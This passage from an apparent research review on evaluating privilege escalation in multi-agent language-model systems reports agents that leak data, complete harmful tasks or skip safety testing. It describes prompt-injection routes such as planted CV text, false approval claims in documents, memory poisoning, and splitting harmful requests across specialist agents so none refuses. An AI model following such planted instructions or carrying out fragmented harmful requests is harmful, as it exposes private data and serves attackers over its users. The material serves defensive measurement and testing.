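In *OMNI-LEAK*, a program counts an attack as successful if the data received at the attacker's address exactly matches the expected data. Nobody has to judge whether an agent "seemed compromised", and a recorded success is almost certainly a real leak.

The number of attempted escalations can differ greatly from the number that succeed. Mellafe Zuvic's attack success rate counts every unauthorised call a model tries to make, including blocked ones. In one payment test, two models attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials, and an authorisation check outside the model blocked every attempt. The attempt rate was 100% and the unauthorised payout rate was zero. Both rates are useful, but only the payout rate measures escalation. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues log proposed and executed actions separately.

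Testers can check an attack's effects even when the attacker's goal is harder to match exactly. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores attacks with yes/no checks on tool calls and sent emails. For free-form text, a program first extracts the relevant part, such as the body of an email to one recipient, and a language model then answers a specific question about only that part. The benchmark scores the attack separately from the user's task because a run can complete both.

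The strict rule in *OMNI-LEAK* misses some harm. It counts an attack as a failure if the notification agent sends every Social Security number to the wrong outside address. The authority-based definition counts the same attack as an escalation, because the attacker caused the company's account to send private data to a stranger, which the attacker had no permission to do. Testers can keep the strict count for completed thefts and add a second count of private data sent to any unauthorised recipient.

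The number of leaks a strict rule misses will vary from test to test. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), which tested attacks on users' credentials, recorded partial leaks separately and found 2 in 288 runs, compared with 241 full compromises.

The rule also ignores attacks that disrupt the agents without leaking anything. On the 100-row database, o4-mini leaked nothing under attack, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 100% to about 77% when planted text was present. *LivePI* (2026) handles such cases by distinguishing an agent that takes steps towards the attacker's goal from one that achieves it. Scoring each stage of an attack helps to explain a failure, but the verified effect should remain the measure of escalation.

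### Tests on newer models

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence for multi-agent systems, comes closest to a rerun on 2026 models. Naik and colleagues had not released code or data at the time, so Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt the system from its description. They kept the three agents, the types of attack and the ordinary questions, but wrote new attack texts and added some cases. They scored each of 1,000 attacked runs from 0 (no exposure) to 1 (a complete leak).

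When the three newer models faced these texts without any added defence, average exposure was 0.1% for GPT-5.6-Terra, 0.1% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 16.3% for Grok-4.3. GPT-5.6-Terra and Muse-Glimmer-30B also completed fewer of the harmless or authorised tasks (65.2% and 77.6%) than Grok-4.3 (87.4%). Their low exposure might partly reflect agents failing to pass data along at all, which is another reason to report benign utility beside any leak rate.

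These scores can't be converted into E. An average of 16.3% over 1,000 runs could come from 163 complete leaks, which would give E = 7. It could also come from 326 runs that each exposed half the data. None of those would count under the strict rule, so E would be infinite. A rerun should report complete leaks as well as the average, so readers can compare models across years.

The results in *From Monoliths to Swarms* are less encouraging about newer models, though they come from a different test. The paper's attack obtained users' credentials in 100% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 99% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 96% with GPT-5.2 and 40% with GPT-5.4. These figures combine single-agent and multi-agent systems, so they are not rates of escalation between agents. They do show that a newer model can resist almost every attack in one set while another of similar age leaks credentials almost every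 time under a different set.

### How the planted text gets in

Naik and colleagues leave open how the attacker gets text into the public table, because this depends on the system. They suggest the attacker might be a junior employee who can add entries, or a customer whose complaint the company files automatically. A sceptic could reply that anyone who can write to a company's database is already inside, and that the study assumes the hard part of the attack is done.

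This objection is partly wrong. Permission to add a public entry doesn't include permission to read Social Security numbers, so even a junior employee who uses the first to gain the second has escalated. The study starts with the weaker permission and measures how often it leads to the stronger one, as a test of escalation should.

The objection does limit what we can conclude from the leak rates, because *OMNI-LEAK* measures only the chance of a leak once the text is in the database. The overall chance of a leak is that rate multiplied by the chance of getting the text in. If a tenth of would-be attackers can plant the text, the risk from a given attacker is a tenth of the leak rate. The chance of planting it also depends on the field. Few outsiders can edit a department name, and a real database might reject one several sentences long. A complaint form is a more plausible route because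 it is meant to accept long text from strangers.

Similar entry points exist in commercial products. The security company AppOmni found that stored content could lead agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist, an AI assistant for businesses, to take unauthorised actions even with protective features switched on. According to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), an attacker could use the agents' ability to discover and recruit one another to copy company data, change records and escalate privileges. AppOmni's Aaron Costello described this as expected behaviour under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI. One product can't show how common such entry points are, but it makes the assumption in *OMNI-LEAK* reasonable.

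A tester can avoid the problem by naming the entry point in the threat model and using it. The tester logs in with the attacker's account, or fills in the public form, and submits the attack text there instead of writing it straight into the database. Any length limits, filters or human review then apply as they would to a real attacker, and the tester can report both how often the text gets through and how often it leads to a leak.

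## Comparing with a single agent to show what interaction adds

A planted CV may get the staff records sent to an outside address, but one agent with all the same tools might have leaked them more often. To find out whether dividing the work among four agents helped the applicant, a tester has to run the same attack without the interaction and compare the results.

### Four roles that interaction can play

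Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure. An inherited failure stays much the same without the interaction. An amplified failure can also happen without it, but interaction makes the failure more likely, longer-lasting, further-reaching or more damaging. A failure created by composition appears only when agents or steps are combined. In the fourth role, the failure is of a property that exists only between agents. For example, if a company requires two agents to approve each payment independently, they break that rule by secretly coordinating, which a single agent can't do.

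| Role of interaction | Comparison | Result that supports the label |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | One agent with the same tools, task and attack | The attack succeeds about as often |
| Amplified | One agent with the same tools, task and attack | The attack succeeds less often or does less damage |
| Created by composition | The same system with a link removed, or each part alone | The failure disappears |
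| Defined between agents | The same agents with a changed relation, such as no private channel | The failure changes with the relation |

Removing an agent or a link is informative only if the protected property still makes sense afterwards. A single-agent comparison works for the applicant's attack because staff records are just as private when one agent handles them as when four do. It would be meaningless for the payment rule, which depends on two approving agents. For that rule, the tester has to keep both agents and change how they interact, for example whether they can exchange messages before they vote.

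When a failure comes from combining parts, the tester can also try each part separately. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on conjunctive prompt attacks, which split a harmful instruction into fragments that look less suspicious on their own. The experimenters tested single fragments as well as the combination. If the attack works only when the fragments are combined, the combination caused the harm.

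Removing a link can also stop an attack merely by disabling a function that legitimate tasks need. For example, if the orchestrator can no longer reach the mail agent, the office sends no emails at all. A tester should therefore report benign utility for both versions of the system.

### How often studies make the comparison

Few evaluations include the single-agent comparison they need. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 study at least one failure that could be inherited or amplified, but only six of those 21 run a single agent for comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works on a multi-agent system, but not whether it would have worked equally well on a single agent.

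Thirty-six works, many of them already counted above, study failures with no meaningful single-agent counterpart. Twelve of these include a comparison focused on the relation between agents. For example, MESA removes or masks individual communication links, and CalBench, which measures privacy, compares ways of coordinating while holding fixed what each agent privately knows. The other 24 use some other control or have no clear comparison of this kind. The groups overlap (21 + 36 is more than 44), so one can't add six and twelve to get the number of works with a sound baseline.

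A single-agent baseline is needed only to support claims that an attack is a multi-agent problem, or that splitting up the work made things better or worse. A company choosing between two defences for a system it already runs can compare them on that system without one.

### How dividing a task changes refusals

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams by giving both the same harmful requests, taken from three benchmarks designed for single agents. BrowserART has 100 web tasks involving phishing, fraud and similar abuses. OS-Harm tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and the comparison used 44 of its tasks. RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests to write malicious code.

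All 13 configurations used the same tasks and scoring rules. One was a standalone agent with every tool. The other 12 were teams that differed in their roles, in who could message whom, and in how much of its own or others' earlier work each agent could see.

Each run ended in one of four outcomes:

- The system refused during planning.
- An agent refused after the work had been handed out.
- The system took at least one harmful action but did not finish the task.
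- The system completed the harmful task.

With GPT-4o on BrowserART, the standalone agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks. Teams made up of an orchestrator and specialists, with each specialist limited to certain browser actions, completed 38% with two specialists, 27% with three, and 31% with four. The teams also completed slightly more of the legitimate tasks, at 95% to 98% compared with 93% for the standalone agent. A developer who tested only usefulness would therefore have preferred the teams and missed the added risk.

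Adding a second agent did not always increase harm. When the orchestrator passed a whole plan to one general-purpose executor, the pair completed 5% of the harmful tasks. Under stepwise control, where the executor returns to the orchestrator after each action, they completed 3%.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise under specialists to fragmentation. In one task, a user asks for an email that impersonates a vendor to obtain confidential project details. The standalone agent refuses. In the team, the orchestrator tells one specialist to fill in the address, subject and body, and another to click "Send". Each specialist starts every step with only the orchestrator's latest instruction in its context, so neither receives the whole request.

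This explains why the specialists rarely refused, but not why the orchestrator refused less often. The orchestrator sees the full request in all of these teams, yet refusals at the planning stage fell from 82% under stepwise control to 40% with two specialists. Managing specialists seems to have made the orchestrator less likely to refuse, perhaps because it was instructed to keep dispatching them.

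The effect of specialisation also depends heavily on the model. The table gives the percentage of BrowserART's harmful tasks that each system completed.

| Model | Standalone agent | Stepwise control | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 3 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 11 | 40 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 31 | 42 |

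GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of these tasks in any configuration, and on RedCode-Gen it completed almost none. But when its orchestrator handed a detailed plan to one executor, planning refusals on BrowserART fell from 93% to 61%, and the share of runs with some harmful action but no completed task rose from 3% to 25%. On OS-Harm, simple delegation raised its completed tasks from 11.4% to 15.9%, but this is a difference of two tasks out of 44, too small to count as a trend.

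Differences of a few points throughout the study deserve the same caution, partly because language models judged the outcomes. After a round of corrections, the researchers checked 10% of the remaining logs by hand and disagreed with the recorded outcome in 7% of those they checked. They corrected these errors, but the unchecked logs probably contain more. The increase from 10% to 38% is far too large to come from such errors, but the decrease from 10% to 3% is less certain.

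### Changing who talks to whom

The same study varied the topology, or which agents can send messages to which others. In a star, all messages go through the orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, any agent can delegate to any other. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks completed with GPT-4o.

| Environment | Standalone agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
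|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| RedCode-Gen | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| OS-Harm | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

No topology was safest everywhere. The star was the most dangerous for web tasks, and the chain for writing code. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the coding chain resembles a normal engineering process, from design to code to review to testing, so a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches later agents. The ranking also varied by model. With Llama 70B on BrowserART, the mesh did slightly worse than the star (36% against 35%).

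These comparisons change more than the message routes. Going from a star to a chain also removes the orchestrator. The researchers say each agent in the mesh can see the overall goal, which may be why the GPT-4o mesh refused more web tasks. To isolate the effect of the routes, a tester would have to keep the same agents, give them the same information and change one link at a time.

Giving agents more memory had no consistent effect. When all agents could see the full history of actions and reasoning, the share of RedCode-Gen tasks that GPT-4o completed rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star but fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. On BrowserART, the star barely changed, from 31% to 33%. With samples of this size, all of these shifts could be due to chance, but they do undermine the assumption that seeing more of each other's work reliably makes agents safer.

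### Lost refusals are not crossed permissions

Hagag and colleagues studied attacks in which a malicious user types in the harmful request. They state that they did not test indirect prompt injection, poisoned memory or hostile agents inside the system. This limits how far their results apply to privilege escalation.

The user who asks for the deceptive email can already open the browser, write the same email and send it. The standalone agent has every tool that the team has, so moving from one agent to several gives the user no new access. The increase from 10% to 38% reflects the system refusing less often, and none of it is escalation under the authority-based definition.

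Escalation could still become easier if the agents carry out requests that a single agent would have refused. In the office example, a records agent that could see the CV might object to a request for staff details, but it sees only the orchestrator's short instruction. This matters most when the personnel manager is logged in, because the database is then accessible and the agent's judgement may be the last safeguard. Testers would have to measure that case with an outside attacker, since the rates for malicious users don't apply to it.

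### A baseline with no internal boundary

A matched single agent does all the office's work alone, so it needs the document reader, the database and the mail account, and has no internal boundary for an attack to cross. If the tester counts only authority that passes from one agent to another, the single agent scores zero by definition, and the multi-agent system can never score better.

The tester should score the same end effect in the single-agent and multi-agent systems, which here is whether private staff records reached someone with no right to them. The applicant's permissions don't depend on how many agents the company runs, so a leak violates them equally in both systems. The database must also enforce the same rules in both, with the same manager logged in.

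Different baselines then answer different questions:

| System given the same planted CV | What the leak rate shows |
|---|---|
| The reader agent alone, with only its own tools | Whether the attack needs another agent's authority |
| One agent with all the tools | Whether dividing the work made the leak more or less likely |
| The four agents with one link removed | Whether the leak depends on that link |

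Suppose the reader alone never leaks the records, one agent with all the tools leaks them in 30% of runs, and the four agents together leak them in 12%. Dividing the work has made the company safer, but the remaining leaks are still escalations between agents, because the reader could not have caused them alone. Whether interaction amplifies a failure is therefore a separate question from whether authority crosses between agents.

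The choice of outcome can affect whether a team of agents appears safer than a single agent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents disclosed sensitive information that a task did not require. Final outputs contained such information in 43.2% of single-agent runs and 27.2% of multi-agent runs. But messages between agents contained it in 68.8% of multi-agent runs, and it appeared in messages, shared memory or final outputs in 68.9%.

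A single agent sends no messages to other agents, so counting such messages makes teams look worse partly because of how the measure is defined. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept this and call the final output the only fair measure for comparing single-agent and multi-agent systems. They still include internal messages in their measure of overall risk because systems log and store them, and an attacker or an infrastructure provider might read the stored copies. That concern is reasonable, but a test of escalation should count an internal message only if it gives an agent or a person information that their permissions forbid. The tester can report other internal messages separately as exposure.

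Even the final outputs may not be directly comparable. *AgentLeak* assigns 400 of its 1,000 scenarios to single agents and 600 to teams, so the two rates seem to come from different tasks. Half of the scenarios also have no attacker. The 16-point gap is therefore weak evidence that dividing the work prevents leaks.

### Keeping the tasks equal

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a closer match in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by converting *AgentDojo* into a multi-agent benchmark, MultiAgentDojo. It keeps the user tasks and the 35 attacker goals but divides each environment's tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. In the office workspace, for example, separate agents handle email, calendar and file storage.

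They then checked that dividing the work had not made the legitimate tasks harder. With no attack and no added defence, five models completed an average of 71.0% of tasks as single agents and 71.7% as teams. Because these rates are so close, a tester could run the same attacks on both benchmarks and attribute most of any difference in the results to the division of work.

Peters-Gill and colleagues used the benchmark mainly to study the CaMeL defence, which fixes an agent's program before the agent reads any untrusted data. They gave every agent in the team its own CaMeL protection, which secured each agent individually but not the team as a whole.

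The gap occurs when one agent delegates to another. In their demonstration, a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contains a planted request to email the same data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator treat that text as data, and their programs don't change. But the orchestrator puts the summary in its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treats everything from the orchestrator as its user's request, so it writes a program that also sends the email.

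This failure arises from combining the agents. The planted text cannot change the program of the agent that retrieves it, and gains influence only when another agent receives it as an instruction. To confirm the cause, the researchers revised the protocol between the agents so that each must send instructions and retrieved data through separate channels. They call the revised protocol multi-CaMeL.

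| Protection | Average attack success over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents used this route, though there were only about nine successes in 4,745 cases (0.2%). None succeeded once the channels were separate. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, any team of this kind with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data has this weakness, meaning that some user request will let the data change what the team does. The benchmark's fixed attacks weren't written to exploit this weakness, so their success rate may be a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

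Protecting each agent separately did stop one attack that depends on hijacking a particular agent. When Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the system from *OMNI-LEAK* with CaMeL on each agent, the planted text could not make the database agent query the private table, and no attack succeeded. They ran only five trials, so the result is better evidence for the reasoning than for any particular attack success rate.

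### Why teams check less than single agents

Baselines can also help explain why a team fails. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why teams of Claude models, with no attacker present, sometimes behave less safely than one agent using the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible on the data provided. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished software caught.

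The team had a project manager and eight programmers, who could not message one another. The manager split the software into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The team's average safety score was lower than a single agent's by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. The gap was only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and about 5 points with Opus 4.1.

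A second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, gave a different ranking. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a small gap on one task doesn't show that a model will work safely in teams elsewhere, and each new system needs its own baseline.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete software on real data, noticed that the software was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Programmers responsible for one part often never ran the whole program.

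Across all five models, the sepsis gap was 24.1 points. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced it to 3.9 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. They account for only 16% of the recommender gap, and that share is not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but a weak one for the recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that the shares are not causal, because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.

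Their choice of baseline is worth copying. Some of their remedies added safety instructions to the team's prompts, which might have improved a single agent too. So they tested a single agent with the ordinary prompt and again with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, and used the range between the two results as the target. A tester who adds security warnings to a multi-agent system should likewise give them to the single agent. Otherwise, the warnings could hide a weakness in the team's structure.

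Responsibility could diffuse in a similar way among the office's agents. The reader agent may assume that the orchestrator will judge the CV's contents, and the mail agent may assume that someone has already approved the recipient. To test this, an evaluator could plant the attack for both the team and the single agent, and record whether any agent checked where the request came from.

In the sepsis study, adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer who could change any file. For a company that separates permissions for security, such a lead creates a risk, because an agent that can inspect and alter everyone's work is a valuable target. A red team should therefore attack the lead as well as the agents it protects.

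## Breaking attack success into stages

Suppose a tester runs the four-agent office 100 times with the planted CV, and the staff records leak in 12 runs. A matched baseline can show whether dividing the work contributed to those leaks, but not why the attack failed in the other 88 runs. The reader agent may have left the applicant's instruction out of its summary, or the mail agent may have tried to send the records to an address that the mail server blocked. A single ASR counts both as failed attacks, although they reveal different strengths and weaknesses in the system.

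### What the rate counts

Thirteen of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited compute an attack success rate (ASR). These 13 use different units and count different events as success, so 60% in one benchmark can't be directly compared with 60% in another. Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the name, as in "per-message ASR" or "per-run ASR".

Even a single study can produce very different rates. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They used 14 attack routes with 50 attack texts each, and counted a success when an agent acted outside its permitted scope. They report three headline figures:

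| Rate | Unit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | Agents | Four of the six agents violated their scope at least once |
| 43% | Attempts through tool outputs | Average over four of the 14 routes |
| 31.2% | Attempts through any route | Average over all 14 routes |

The 67% is the share of agents that were successfully attacked at least once, not the chance that a given attack works, so it can rise but not fall as testers make more attempts. Even the least effective route worked 16% of the time, and at that rate 50 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. Paul and Nandy's list of routes also names exactly four agents as specific targets, so the 67% may mainly reflect which agents they targeted.

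The 31.2% average may not describe any real system either. Paul and Nandy tested each route on three models and reported the highest of the three rates. If different models did worst on different routes, no single model was as vulnerable as the average suggests.

None of the three figures measures escalation. When Paul and Nandy used infrastructure rules to limit each agent to the tools for its role, they stopped every privilege escalation in their tests. But attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, and attacks through messages between agents 31% of the time. The average attack success rate across all 14 routes fell only from about 31% to 26%, so most of the successful attacks it counted did not involve the use of a forbidden tool.

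Whether a model looks dangerous can also depend on which event counts as success. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of authorisation in business agents, separates reading a protected record from taking a more substantive forbidden action. Gemini 4 Neon read protected records in 81.7% of the unauthorised cases where access was restricted, but never went on to do substantive harm. Its attack success rate is 81.7% if a forbidden read counts as success and zero otherwise. A test of escalation should report such reads separately from cases where the record reaches the attacker.

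The number of tries matters too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an ASR for jailbreaks usually counts goals achieved, not individual attacks that worked. They re-examined a study that reported 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 responses per goal in which to succeed, and the second had one. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K responses is

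1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1% and K = 392, this gives 98%. An attack that almost always fails can therefore have a high ASR if the tester makes enough attempts and keeps the best.

Errors by the judge that scores the runs can also create a difference between equally vulnerable systems. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes detected) × α + (share of failures mistaken for successes) × (1 − α).

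Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both but makes different kinds of error on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Checking for a verified effect, such as an email arriving, largely avoids this problem. The problem is harder to avoid in the earlier steps of an attack, where a tester may need a judge to decide whether one agent believed another.

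### Five stages from planted text to effect

An attack that escalates through several agents can be divided into five stages. For the planted CV, they are:

| Stage | What happens in the office | Where the tester looks |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The reader agent opens the CV | Its tool log |
| Passed on | The reader's summary carries the request to the orchestrator, which delegates it | Messages between agents |
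| Accepted | The records and mail agents treat the request as part of the manager's task | Their plans and replies |
| Attempted | They call the database and the mail tool | Tool calls, including blocked ones |
| Takes effect | The staff records arrive at the applicant's address | The receiving mailbox |

The end-to-end success rate is the product of the chances of getting from each stage to the next:

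Pr(effect) = Pr(read) × Pr(passed on | read) × Pr(accepted | passed on) × Pr(attempted | accepted) × Pr(effect | attempted).

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is measured only on the runs that reached every earlier stage, so the formula doesn't assume that the stages are independent. For the formula to hold, a run must count as reaching a stage only if it also reached all the earlier ones.

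In this invented example, systems A and B are each attacked 1,000 times. Each percentage is the share of runs at one stage that continued to the next.

| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Passed on | 200 (20%) | 800 (80%) |
| Accepted | 160 (80%) | 600 (75%) |
| Attempted | 120 (75%) | 480 (80%) |
| Takes effect | 120 (100%) | 120 (25%) |

Both systems have an ASR of 12%. System A depends on its reader agent, which drops the planted request four times out of five, and nothing in the system stops a forbidden action once an agent attempts it. If an attacker found wording that got past the reader 80% of the time and the later percentages stayed the same, the ASR would rise to 48%. System A needs an authorisation check on its privileged tools.

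System B already has such a check, but a quarter of the forbidden actions get through. The tester should find out what those actions have in common and correct the rules. System B's agents are also much easier to persuade, so if the check failed completely, the system's ASR would rise to 48% as well. Training the reader agent to be more suspicious would help B but do little for A, whose reader already stops most attacks.

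The later percentages might change in practice, because a request subtle enough to get past a strict reader may also be more convincing to the agents that receive it. A tester therefore can't predict how a new system with A's reader and B's authorisation check will perform by combining their separate results.

Existing systems show the same pattern. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that persist in an agent's memory, tools or shared files and take effect during a later task, and recorded the furthest stage each run reached. Two agent programs, OpenCode and Hermes Agent, had similar ASRs of 10.08% and 10.81%. But failed attacks on OpenCode more often ended with the agent having met the planted content without visibly acting on it, while those on Hermes Agent more often ended after the content had influenced the agent's work or after an unsafe action that didn't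 succeed. The two programs ran different models, so this comparison can't show whether the program or the model caused the difference.

*HarnessSafe* also reports a run separately, and never counts it as safe, if the agent fails to finish its workflow, for example because the software doesn't support a step. Other tests should do the same. Hagag and colleagues similarly distinguished completed harm from partial harm and two kinds of refusal, though their work concerned malicious users.

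### Recording the stages correctly

A large public data set shows how easily the formula can go wrong. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, participants tried to make a single email assistant send an unauthorised message. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) labels the stages that about 460,000 submissions reached. The challenge's defences caught 49.66% of submissions after the assistant retrieved them. Another 46.80% got past the defences but led to no tool call, and 0.72% achieved the attacker's full goal.

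Calculating the chance of a tool call after bypassing the defences requires counting both events in the same submissions, because dividing total tool calls by total bypasses can be misleading. In the challenge's first phase, 50.62% of submissions bypassed the defences and 11.11% produced a tool call, so the division gives about 22%. But the two large groups above account for over 96% of all submissions, so less than 4% could have done both. The true chance is therefore well below 22%, and many of the recorded tool calls must have come from submissions that the defences caught.

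Measuring the stages in separate runs causes a similar problem. In *SafeClawBench*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first judged whether a model's written response went along with an attack. They then gave the model a matching task with working tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no real damage. Across 12,000 matched cases, they observed 347 harmful effects in the sandbox, 291 of them in cases where the written response had passed as safe, so the written test was a poor guide to what the same model would do with tools. The model was called separately for each test and may have behaved differently, partly because it had tools only in the second, so the result doesn't mean that 291 attacks took effect without being accepted.

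Evaluators can follow an attack within a single run by putting a unique marker in the planted text. Wang (2026) did this in *Kill-Chain Canaries* with two agents that shared a memory. The first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, and the second read the summary and could send a report. Wang recorded whether the marker appeared in the web page result, the saved summary, the second agent's input and an outgoing tool call.

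| Model | Runs | Marker in saved summary | Marker in outgoing tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

With either Claude model, the first agent left the marker out of every summary. The ASR was zero, but the second agent had no chance to resist the attack, so these runs don't show whether it would have. In the other runs, every marker that reached a summary also reached an outgoing tool call, so the second agent added no protection. These models are old by late 2026 and the samples are small, but the method would work equally well with newer models.

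If an agent paraphrases the instruction and drops the marker, the tester will record that the attack stopped even though the request was still passed on. This matters because in *OMNI-LEAK* a weaker model's paraphrase helped the planted instruction get past Claude Sonnet 4. Testers should therefore also check summaries for the request itself, and use the final effect to catch any attacks they lost track of.

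A low success rate can also come from a poor attack. In a separate single-agent scenario, Wang planted text instructing agents to raise their own privileges before taking a restricted action. The attack worked in only 2 of 132 runs. Wang attributes this mostly to the attack's openly hostile wording and does not treat the result as evidence that the models resist privilege escalation.

### Judgment Bypass Rate and Unsafe Action Rate

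Acceptance is the hardest stage to observe because an agent may carry out a request without saying why. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) made acceptance measurable in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* by giving one agent the job of approving requests.

Their pipeline has four parts. A Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which retrieves documents and summarises them. A Validator reviews the summary and approves or rejects the task. If it approves, an Executor carries out the action on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator use a language model, and the other two follow fixed rules. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, labelled 36 as safe and 24 as unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, giving 180 trials in each condition.

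They measured two rates:

- The Judgment Bypass Rate (JBR) is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack got around the Validator's genuine review.
- The Unsafe Action Rate (UAR) is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.

Of the five stages, JBR measures acceptance and UAR measures the effect. The defence acts between these two stages. When authorisation is on, the Executor requires a signed, single-use token for the task and checks the action against a written policy. Safin and colleagues tested two attacks, which they call memory poisoning and agent hijacking. Agent hijacking plants a false claim of prior approval in a document that the Researcher retrieves.

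| Attack | Authorisation | JBR | UAR | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Injected document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Injected document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The second row shows the study's main result, which is that the Validator was compromised in every trial but no unsafe action took place. A tester who recorded only the UAR might have concluded that the Validator had resisted the attack, and then trusted it in a system without an authorisation check.

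### How much these results prove

The 100% JBR for the memory-poisoning attack is true by construction, because the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forges an approval without calling the language model. The result therefore does not show how often poisoned memory would fool a real Validator. The attack tests the last step, from an approved action to an effect. That is a legitimate test, since a good authorisation check should work even when every agent before it has failed, but the first four stages remain unmeasured.

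The 0% UAR was also close to guaranteed, because the policy that the Executor consulted in the main experiment was a copy of the safe and unsafe labels used to score the trials. Safin and colleagues recognise this and say the result shows that the software enforced a policy it was given, not that it discovered which actions are unsafe.

They therefore repeated the attacks with an independently written policy, a list of which actions may be applied to which resources. This policy used only the proposed action and its scope, and had no access to the labels. The UAR stayed at 0% for both attacks, and the share of safe tasks blocked under the document attack was similar, at 46.3% compared with 49.1%.

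This check partly answers the objection, because it shows that general rules can separate these 60 tasks correctly without copying the labels. But the policy agreed with the labels on every task, so an Executor that obeyed it had to produce the same zero. One group also wrote both the policy and the tasks. A stronger check would use a policy from one group and unsafe tasks from another, including some that the policy's writers had not anticipated.

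Safin and colleagues also tested the two parts of the authorisation check, the token and the policy, separately, using a single seed. They assumed the attacker had stolen the key used to sign tokens. Under that assumption, the policy alone stopped every unsafe action and the token alone stopped none, because a valid signature shows which key signed an approval but not whether the action is allowed. The token might still help against an attacker without the key, but the study didn't test that case.

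The injected-document attack can't show whether authorisation works, because it caused no unsafe action even with authorisation off. The Validator rejected every unsafe task, so no attempt reached the Executor's check, and Pr(effect | attempted) would be zero divided by zero. The 0% UAR with authorisation on is accurate, but it can't be credited to authorisation.

The visible harm from this attack was to legitimate work. The planted claim of approval made the Validator more likely to block tasks, and without the defence it blocked 59.3% of safe ones. With authorisation on, 49.1% of safe tasks were blocked. This difference reflects variation in the Validator's decisions, because the authorisation check acts after the Validator and can only block more tasks. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (53% to 66% without the defence, and 28% to 70% with it).

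A further experiment provides a little of the missing evidence. The researchers added an Observer (a call to the same model) to delete false claims of approval before the Validator sees them. With authorisation on, the share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, and the JBR rose from 0% to 4.2% (3 of the 72 unsafe trials). In those three trials, a working Validator mistakenly approved an unsafe task and the authorisation check stopped it. Such mistakes are more realistic than a forged approval, but three trials are far too few to estimate the check's reliability.

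### Making sure the attack reaches the defence

A tester can avoid this problem by collecting real mistakes from a model and submitting each one with and without the defence. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, did this with five small open models, each working as a single agent. After a model read planted text, Hagverdiyev saved its next tool request and sent the same request to services with different permissions. Any difference in the outcome came from the permissions, because the model's decision was fixed.

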